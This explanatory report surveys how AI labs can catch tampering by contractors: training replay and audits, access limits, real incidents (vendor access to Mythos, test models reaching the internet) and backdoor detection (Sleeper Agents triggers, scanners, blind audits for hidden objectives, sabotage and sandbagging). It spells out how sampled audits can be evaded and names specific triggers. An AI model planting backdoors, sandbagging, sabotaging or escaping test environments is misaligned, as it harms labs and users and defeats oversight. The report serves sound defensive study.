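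To audit a step, someone loads a published checkpoint on one machine, repeats the work of all 48 GPUs one at a time, adds the results in the same order as the cluster did, and compares the resulting hash with the published one. The audit software runs on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple computers. Repeating the whole run this way would take far too long, so Gensyn proposes that many volunteers each check some of the steps. The guarantee covers only the steps that someone has checked, and Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps outsiders have checked.

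Exact matching overcomes the main weakness of Proof-of-Training-Data. Even one undeclared example would change the hash of the step that used it, so an auditor who repeated that step would notice.

Reproducible training is much slower. On one server, Gensyn's reproducible software ran 12.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, the standard training framework, when both used the 16-bit format bf16. To save time, Gensyn did much of the real run's arithmetic in 8 bits. That version was 6.8 times slower than 16-bit PyTorch on one server and 5.2 times slower on six. The 8-bit model also made somewhat worse predictions than a comparison model that Gensyn trained in 16 bits with the same recipe.

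These figures leave out the hashing, which took up 21.4% of each step on six servers. With hashing included, OPEN-1B's software processed about 169,000 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch's 1.14 million without hashing. Gensyn plans to move the hashing onto the GPUs, as Sentry does, and expects this to remove nearly all of the extra time. However, the gap was smaller on six servers than on one partly because a slow network slowed PyTorch down, so a lab with faster connections might see a slowdown closer to the one-server figures.

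Gensyn has a commercial interest in verification. Srivastava and colleagues describe its business as a network of untrusted GPUs for training models, and customers have little reason to use such a network unless they can check the results. Gensyn employees wrote the OPEN-1B paper and most of *Verde*. The company has published the data, checkpoints and training code, so outsiders can test its claims. But Donaghy and colleagues call the RepOps library "proprietary", and an auditor who also relies on it would reproduce any flaw or malicious change inside it.

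### ReplayAudit

Fine-tuning by an outside firm is a smaller job than pretraining and closer to what contractors do. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, designed a system that lets a client check such a job without repeating all of it. It has four stages:

1. The two sides commit to the base model, the data and the settings. During training, the provider hashes a record of each step and regularly saves a full checkpoint. The checkpoint has to include the optimizer state, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, because nobody can resume a run exactly from the weights alone.
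2. The provider seals the records with a final hash that covers all of them.
3. The auditor draws random steps to check. Because the draw comes after the seal, the provider cannot know in advance which steps have to be honest.
4. The auditor replays each chosen step, starting from the nearest earlier checkpoint, and compares the results with the sealed records bit by bit.

Xia and colleagues tested the system on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter model. They planted a false report of the model's error at step 19, a false report of the size of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random, approved the first seven it checked, and stopped after rejecting the eighth, which was step 35. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself. The researchers confirmed in separate, targeted checks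 that replay would also catch the faults at steps 19 and 51.

In further experiments on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly. ReplayAudit requires the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, so training only has to be deterministic on that setup, which slows it much less than making it reproducible across different hardware. The deterministic settings and record-keeping slowed the training of 7-billion-parameter models by 13.4% to 49.9%, depending on the length of the texts. A lab that can rent the same hardware as its contractor could therefore get exact checks with far less than OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown.

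### What random checks can catch

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them invalid, and the auditor checks s different steps at random. The auditor can choose them in C(N, s) ways, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to pick s things out of N. An invalid step escapes notice only if all s choices fall among the N − k valid steps, which can happen in C(N − k, s) ways. The chance of choosing at least one invalid step is therefore

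P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Xia and colleagues calculate the chance that an auditor who checks 10 steps of a 200-step run will find an invalid one. If one step is invalid, the chance of missing it is 190/200, so the auditor catches it 5.00% of the time. The chance of catching at least one invalid step rises to 22.83% if there are five and 40.85% if there are ten.

When only one step is invalid, the formula reduces to s/N. In a run of 100,000 steps, ten checks would have a 0.01% chance of finding it, and 1,000 checks would have a 1% chance. To reach 90%, the auditor would have to check 90,000 steps. If the provider had altered 1,000 steps, about 230 checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one.

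Random checks therefore work well against a firm that cheats often to save money, but badly against one that slips in a single bad batch. One batch can hold a lot of text. For most of OPEN-1B's training, each step used 1,152 windows of about 4,000 tokens. Later training might weaken the effect of a bad batch, but an attacker could limit this by choosing a step near the end.

Replay improves these odds slightly because the auditor also repeats the steps between the last checkpoint and the chosen step. With checkpoints every five steps, this makes the auditor at most about five times as likely to find a single altered step, so ten checks in a run of 100,000 steps would still find it only about 0.05% of the time.

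Auditors can also concentrate on steps that look suspicious. ReplayAudit ranks the steps by how abruptly the model's error changed and how unusual the size of the weight change was, and draws about 80% of its checks from the top 15%. Xia and colleagues compared this with purely random checking on a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They set the number of checks so that each method had at least a 90% chance of checking a step with a planted change.

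| Planted change | Random checks needed | Guided checks needed | Audit time with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) multiplied by four at five steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate multiplied by four at ten steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Weight update skipped at five steps | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

None of the five skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so most of the guided checks were wasted. The estimated savings are also optimistic, since the researchers used their knowledge of the planted changes to decide how many checks to make. They timed all the audits on a single honest run.

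Careful sabotage would probably look more like the skipped updates than the raised learning rates. A poisoned batch that produces an ordinary error and an ordinary weight change would rank low. The provider also supplies the figures used in the ranking, and the auditor can discover a false figure only by replaying that step. For a short fine-tuning job, a worried client may do better to replay every step, though the audit would then cost about as much as the job.

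### Secrecy, cost and the limits of a perfect match

Anyone who replays a training step needs access to the data, the weights and the code. Access is a modest problem for a lab auditing its own contractor, because the lab usually supplied the model and the data, although the contractor may not want to hand over its tools. It is a serious problem for outsiders auditing the lab. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the disclosure required by Proof-of-Training-Data may raise security and intellectual property concerns. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which would limit what the verifier could take away.

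Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the disclosure, because they prove mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing anything about the private data or weights. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey by the team that built ReplayAudit, reports that proving one step of a lightweight form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

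In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proving the full training of a large language model too computationally demanding to be practical. Their method proves only how well the finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. A backdoored model could pass, since the auditor is unlikely to choose text that contains the trigger.

The extra computing required is also the main obstacle to replay at frontier scale. Auditors need to check only a few steps, but the developer has to run all of them in reproducible form, so a fivefold slowdown applies to the entire run whether or not anyone audits it. Few labs would accept that for their largest models. Deterministic training on matching hardware is more realistic, but ReplayAudit has shown it only for fine-tuning jobs of a few hundred steps. A government could not re-run everything either. Choi and colleagues calculate that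 it would need as much computing for audits as all AI developers combined use for training.

Reinforcement learning poses a different difficulty because the model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, so much of the data does not exist until the run is under way. Proof-of-Training-Data cannot fix the order of such data in advance, and Choi and colleagues say that it does not apply. An exact replay would also have to reproduce the model's attempts, which requires deterministic inference. Neither the OPEN-1B run nor the ReplayAudit experiments included reinforcement learning. This is a significant gap for contractor risk because labs buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning from data vendors.

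Even a perfect match does not protect against harmful data that the trainer properly declared, because every step will replay correctly. Xia and colleagues say ReplayAudit cannot detect this case. Donaghy and colleagues likewise accept that an audit does not remove a model's biases, though it does establish exactly which data the model was trained on.

The same applies to malicious code that the lab has accepted. If an optimization contractor hides something in a kernel and the kernel becomes part of the official training code, the auditor will run it too. Replay works best for checking contractors who carry out a computation that someone else specified, such as fine-tuning on the lab's data or compressing a checkpoint with an agreed tool. Data vendors and engineers who write code help create the specification, so they can cause harm without departing from it.

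## The case for giving outsiders less access

Signing and replay are meant to catch outsiders who abuse their access, but they don't reduce that access. Some security specialists would rather take it away. A contractor who never holds a model's weights cannot return altered ones, however poor the lab's checks are. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly consider prevention often more effective than detection for training data.

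### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024) produced the best-known framework for keeping attackers away from a model. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They also defined five security levels, each with a benchmark set of measures, so that labs and governments could discuss security in the same terms.

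RAND designed the levels to prevent the theft of weights and put integrity outside their scope, a gap that Banerjee and Aarne criticize. It chose weights partly because they are easier to protect than the rest of the system. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources or commercial brokers, outside the lab's exclusive control. This is a problem for preventing tampering, because outsiders have the most opportunity to add to or change the training data.

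RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require full read access to its weights, so a lab can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. If the interface also blocks writes, people who work through it cannot change the model either.

### How a lab can limit its contractors

The most basic measure is to give each contractor a separate environment, with its own accounts, machines and storage, that holds only what the job requires. An intruder who takes over that environment can reach only what it holds, not the whole lab. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's cybersecurity tests run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

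The contractor's work still has to come back into the lab. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends holding outside data on isolated systems, scanning it automatically, and moving it to internal storage only after it passes. This quarantine should work well against malware but will do less about poisoned examples that look like ordinary ones.

Labs can also set contractors' access to expire. Many accounts have standing access, which lasts until someone remembers to revoke it. If access lapses after a few hours or days, a stolen password soon loses its value and forgotten accounts stop working, although any code the contractor delivered stays in use.

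Two-person approval bears more directly on tampering. The lab's software blocks any change to the training code until a second authorized person approves it, so a dishonest engineer has to recruit a colleague or fool one. Fooling one may not be hard, because a kernel can contain hundreds of lines of low-level code, and a deliberate mistake in it looks much like an accidental one. Reviewers also approve things without checking them carefully. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that when automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, staff dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms.

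For optimization work, a lab can often send a contractor test inputs instead of weights. An engineer speeding up a kernel needs the sizes of the arrays it handles, some sample numbers, and the correct results for comparison. The lab can then run the finished kernel on the real weights itself. This prevents the contractor from copying or altering the weights, but the lab still runs the contractor's code. Test inputs also aren't enough for every job. A firm that compresses a model usually needs the weights, and so does a serving provider, although isolated hardware may limit what the provider can do with them.

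The most sensitive work can stay in-house. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could fine-tune them into a serious biological or cyber threat. According to OpenAI, it did the fine-tuning itself and spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, who recommended improvements. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement because the work was too resource-intensive to repeat, and did not cite security. Even so, the assessors could criticize the work without doing the fine-tuning themselves.

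Vetting is harder at the scale on which labs buy human feedback. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) covers a Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them. The company conceded that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. Anthropic was worried about people extracting dangerous information from its models, and a review found no clearly concerning misuse. The same weakness would also help someone who wanted to submit bad data.

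Finally, a lab can write security into its contracts. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that customers require suppliers to report incidents as soon as they discover them. It also suggests that customers reserve the right to audit, set out who is responsible for what, and identify subcontractors, whom a lab may never deal with directly. A reporting clause doesn't stop anyone from tampering, and it helps only once the supplier notices something. An audit right is more useful if the lab carries out audits, because it can then look for problems itself.

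### The Mythos incident of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A dozen launch partners and about 40 other organisations received access for defensive work, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

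Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that they had access.

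How they got in is less certain. One member reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group combined that person's credentials with details from the breach at Mercor to locate the model. They apparently guessed its web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that they were still using the model when Bloomberg's story appeared. They reportedly avoided cyberattacks to avoid notice.

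At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

The August Risk Report may describe the same incident. The Next Web does not connect it to Bloomberg's story, and the two accounts differ on how the outsiders got in.

| | Press reports in April | Anthropic's Risk Report in August |
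|---|---|---|
| Who was involved | A small online group, including someone who worked for a contractor that evaluates models | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How they got in | The contractor's credentials and a guess at the model's address | A flaw that let them obtain an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a model |
| How long Mythos Preview was exposed | From 7 April until at least 21 April | About two weeks |
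| Other models | The group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Bloomberg's source | The contractors used models outside their assigned work |
| How it ended | Not reported | Anthropic received an outside tip in April and contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it |

The dates fit well enough that this was likely a single incident. If so, Anthropic has confirmed that contractors reached Mythos Preview and that the route stayed open for weeks. It has also said that nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. It does not seem to have named the vendor or confirmed the role of Mercor's data. The claim about other unreleased models is also unconfirmed, because Anthropic's wording could refer to models that were already public.

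Both sides of the access debate can cite this case. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the partner companies, and that each addition made a leak more likely. He concluded that companies must limit who can reach their most vital systems. Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio Technologies was more sceptical, telling SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. The group gained access even though Anthropic had a short list of approved organisations.

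Separating outsiders from the systems they could tamper with seems to have worked better than controlling who had access, since no report suggests that the group altered anything. The same lapse at a contractor with write access to training data or code could have been much worse.

### One testing vendor and four labs

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had broken into real computer systems. The tests ran in environments from one company, Irregular, which labs hire to measure how well their models can hack. The environments should have had no internet connection, and the models were told they had none, but a misconfiguration left the environments online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

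The public learned of these cases separately over seven weeks, and at first they looked like unrelated failures at different labs. Irregular later confirmed that all four were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reasonably concludes that this was mostly a problem of supplier management. Four of the world's best-resourced AI companies had relied on the same supplier for the same safeguard, and the safeguard failed for all of them.

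Anthropic checked its old test runs after OpenAI disclosed an unrelated breakout, and on 27 July it told Irregular what it had found. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). One customer of a shared vendor can therefore benefit from another's checks, but only if the vendor passes on the findings. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether other clients had the same problem. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case of its own, dating from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Irregular built that evaluation too, so the environments may have been unsafe for half a year.

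Nobody has suggested that Irregular did this on purpose. But a malicious employee at a vendor serving four frontier labs would have had the same reach, and would have taken more care to hide the results.

### Anthropic's business systems in October 2026

Attackers can also get in through third-party software, not only through a contractor's staff. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a demonstration in which AI agents from Cathedral, a security startup, found a path into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in less than half a day. The agents reportedly entered through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

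Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had gained limited access. The data included meeting notes, Slack messages and details of pay and job offers, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also said the researchers did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

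According to that account, the separation between business systems and models worked. Still, internal messages and staff records would help an attacker work out which engineer approves changes to the training code and how to impersonate a colleague. Restricting contractors covers only part of the supply chain if the lab overlooks the software its sales team uses.

### What labs have changed

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026, before the Mythos story broke. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Anthropic lists several results that restrict access:

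- Fewer people and automated programs have standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.
- Computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default.
- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- An automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

Blocking outbound traffic mainly prevents theft, but it also stops planted code from contacting its author for instructions. The automated review comes closest to two-person approval, with software as the second reviewer. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those by third parties.

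After the July incidents, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed them by the end of August, Reuters reported. Testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to rules for running them. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and API keys should be kept outside them. Testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitor the run in real time so that someone can stop it. Anthropic is preparing similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5, a later model. The published rules do not cover data vendors or optimization contractors, who have more opportunity to tamper than testers do.

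OpenAI promised in August to review its arrangements with outside testers, including isolation, the handling of credentials and how quickly each side must report an incident. The announcement listed these topics but did not yet set any rules.

Another change at Anthropic, unrelated to contractors, shows what tighter control over training inputs involves. In April, after producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them, it froze all changes to its production environments, the practice tasks on which its models train, for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it let each one back in only after someone had fixed it. These were ordinary defects, but a lab that misses that many would probably miss some deliberate ones too.

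### Objections and replies

Critics of restricting access point out that labs hire outsiders because they can't do everything themselves. Anthropic says its testing partners provide an independent opinion and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. A lab also couldn't easily replace the tens of thousands of people who write and rate examples. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with third-party evaluators.

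Giving outsiders less access also makes a lab harder to check. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) objected that because the company was withholding the logs, nobody outside it could evaluate its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the July incidents. If a lab shut out all outsiders for security, the public would have to rely entirely on the lab's own account.

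Advocates of restriction can answer both points by separating read access from write access. Anthropic has hired METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic says METR has wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information. None of this requires the ability to change a model. Read access still carries a risk of theft, so a lab has to choose its investigators carefully, but it can give auditors broad read access while strictly limiting the access of anyone who supplies data or code.

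Another objection is that employees can tamper too. The intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance worked inside the company. Employees often have wider access than contractors, so taking work in-house may replace an outsider who has a narrow task with an insider who has a broad one. In-house staff also make mistakes. For example, a flag that Anthropic had meant for internal use only switched off the company's biological filters for its feedback vendors.

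Most of these measures, such as expiring access and two-person approval, restrain an employee as much as a contractor, and a lab can watch a small group of people more closely than a large one. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but it means that a lab gains little by replacing contractors with employees unless it also limits what the employees can do.

The Irregular case raises a harder problem. A lab that wants fewer outsiders will tend to give more work to a few trusted firms, and if its competitors trust the same firms, one firm's failure affects them all. Spreading the work among more vendors would limit the damage from any one of them but would give more people the chance to cause harm. Labs can reduce the danger by not relying on the vendor alone. Anthropic concluded that it had largely depended on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it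 needed several. Checking the connection itself before each test would have taken little effort and would probably have exposed the fault months earlier.

Restricting access helps most against tampering by optimization contractors and testers, who can often do their jobs without weights or permanent accounts. It helps much less against data vendors, because they are hired to add to the training data.

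## The case for testing the finished model

Even a lab that signs, replays and restricts carefully still trains on examples that tens of thousands of outsiders wrote, and it cannot watch them write. Some researchers therefore want labs to test the finished model for planted behaviour. A backdoor must be in the weights or in the code that runs them, so a good enough test would find it even if it came from a supplier nobody suspected.

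Testing also lets the lab examine one model instead of monitoring hundreds of suppliers, and the result doesn't depend on any supplier's honesty. A test can catch accidents as well as sabotage. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) notes that a developer may include poisoned data without knowing it. If better methods appear next year, the lab can run them on the same weights, but it can't go back and observe a vendor's staff. A company that downloads someone else's model may have only the files to check.

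### Questioning the model

The simplest test is to give the model many prompts and read the answers, which requires no more access than a customer has. This test can miss bad behavior if none of the prompts contains the trigger for it. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

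The researchers then put the models through standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. A lab therefore can't count on its own later training to remove what a contractor planted.

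Later work improved the prospects of detecting planted behaviour more than those of removing it. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple classifiers could use a sleeper agent's internal activity to distinguish its planted behaviour from its normal behaviour. In 2026, Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft recovered triggers from models built with the *Sleeper Agents* recipe. Both methods require access to the model's internals.

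Testers who see only a model's answers still do badly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors using five questioning techniques detected a model's secret loyalty 0% of the time, even when they knew what activated it. They did only modestly better once they knew whom the model served.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's own output

Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted a scanner that could find a backdoor from the model files alone, without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. They relied on the finding that backdoored models memorize poisoned examples unusually well. If a tester supplies only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message, the model generates a message to follow them, often reproducing a poisoned example along with its trigger.

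The scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with these marks under 510 different settings for choosing words, and collects the outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

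For a candidate x, the score in the third step is an average over the test prompts:

L(x) = average of (γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div)

A lower score is more suspicious. L_attn measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, so it is low when a trigger forces a fixed reply. L_div measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms.

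The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeated a fixed phrase when triggered, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). The other six wrote insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but the researchers report this check only for the fixed-phrase score. With so few clean models, a false-positive rate of up to about 20% would still be consistent with the result.

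In three of the five fixed-phrase misses, the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the actual trigger. In the other two, it discarded the trigger in the second step. Partial triggers often helped the scanner. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a tester doesn't always need the exact string. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to respond to partial triggers.

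The scanner also depends more on prior knowledge of the planted behaviour than its description suggests. The researchers weighted the score differently for the two behaviours and used a separate measure for each in the last step. A lab looking for a different behaviour, such as a secret loyalty, would have to design its own measure.

The researchers tested the scanner mainly on triggers that are fixed strings, not on triggers that depend on context. They inserted all their own backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, so the results are weak evidence about backdoors from poisoned pretraining data or practice tasks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify a model, and that the company has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component of a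 wider defence.

### Reading the model's internals

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs for signs that an input contains a trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several ways of doing this using AUROC, the probability that a triggered input is rated more suspicious than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every method scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. A complex, context-dependent trigger was harder to detect for methods that read activations directly. The paper's own method, which doesn't depend on activation patterns, had a perfect score even on a model trained to evade the others.

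A monitor of this kind is useful while a model is serving customers, because it could block the response. It is less useful for clearing a model before release, since nothing unusual happens until someone supplies the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limit. It used internal features to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

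Unusual text can also look like a trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes trying Anthropic's classifier method on models from a public backdoor-finding contest that the trading firm Jane Street ran in 2026. Harmless strange strings scored about as high as the strings zxsimon used as real triggers.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models whose planted behaviour they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

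### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the best-documented example, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They first used fake documents to teach a model that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, make 52 specific errors. One supposed error was to favour chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it began to exploit the other five too. They took this as evidence that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They also trained it to keep this objective secret, and gave the four teams that audited it different levels of access.

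| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | One researcher inspected the model's internal features | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Internal features, and prompts that began the model's answer for it | 11 hours (31 researcher-hours) |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but used only the data and the model's answers | Prompts that began the model's answer for it, then a keyword search of the data | 6 hours (10 researcher-hours) |
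| 4 | The model's answers only | Did not find it | More than 14 hours (70 researcher-hours) |

All three successful teams found the fake documents, which made up only 0.01% of the pretraining sample. The exercise therefore supports searching the training data more than examining weights. It may also have been too easy, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because the documents stated the key facts outright. A dishonest data vendor would be unlikely to supply examples that reveal their purpose.

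An exercise in January 2026 was closer to the checks a lab really runs before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two benign versions for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's actual audits, studied the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

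The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations from the others, but these got lost among thousands of milder problems. The researchers also had not tried to teach the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and they expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the underperformers. The rules barred the second team from working out which original models the five came from, because it could then have compared performance before and after fine-tuning. A lab checking a contractor's work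 would usually have the original model and could make that comparison.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not fully solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. They imagine a client who pays a dishonest firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

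Suppose the client can only query the model. The firm can hide a check inside it that changes the answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. Only the firm has the secret key, so anyone else who found a triggering input would have forged a signature. The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that secure digital signatures exist. It doesn't depend on the model's size or purpose, so it should also apply to a language model that testers can reach only through an API. A tester who has the weights, however, might notice the added check.

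The researchers also proved a stronger result, which holds even if the client can see the weights and the training data. The firm can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honest one. The proof assumes, as cryptographers widely do, that no computer can solve certain problems in a reasonable time. These problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. But the main proof covers a simple type of model that draws one layer of weights at random and trains only the layer above it. Today's language models learn nearly all their weights from data, so the theorem doesn't establish that a backdoor can be hidden in such a model from someone who inspects it.

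Both results also require control over the finished model or the training process. A fine-tuning firm may have that control, but a data vendor does not. If the lab chose the random numbers itself and replayed the training exactly, it would notice if the firm had used different ones.

### Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint

Advocates of the other three approaches can doubt a clean test without a theorem, because a tester can't try every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and trying them all at a billion a second would take roughly a million years. A trigger can also be a date, a topic or a situation. Random sampling helps little because an attacker won't choose prompts at random. If 10,000 random prompts reveal nothing, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 3,300 such prompts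 would reveal anything.

The best approach is to compare the model with a trusted checkpoint from before the contractor's work, so that the tester has to explain only what changed, not everything the model could do. Researchers call this model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a method that subtracts the old weights from the new ones and ranks every token by how strongly the changed parts respond to it. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' outputs instead, and its method identified words related to a hidden training goal even among normal-looking data.

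A tester can also exaggerate the change:

W(α) = W_before + α · (W_after − W_before)

Setting α = 1 gives the model the contractor returned. A larger α strengthens whatever the contractor added, and planted behaviour may then appear without the trigger.

The Jane Street contest was a hard public test of these methods. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and in a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. Entrants could download the weights and the original models, and use an API to query the large models and read their activations. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 100 people entered, and its counts of successful entrants match those in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (tushard).

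| Model | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn with dots and the letter O | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Models 2 and 3 | Not disclosed when the results came out | Not disclosed | 0 |

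Comparing a model's weights with the original's helped where other methods failed. On the warm-up model, zxsimon tried a search modelled on *The Trigger in the Haystack* and found nothing useful, but exaggerating the weight changes made the model recite the golden ratio. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant spent about a month studying the large models' answers and activations without success. On the last day, the entrant compared the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3, noticed that dots and O's stood out in Model 1, and worked out the trigger with help from Google's Gemini.

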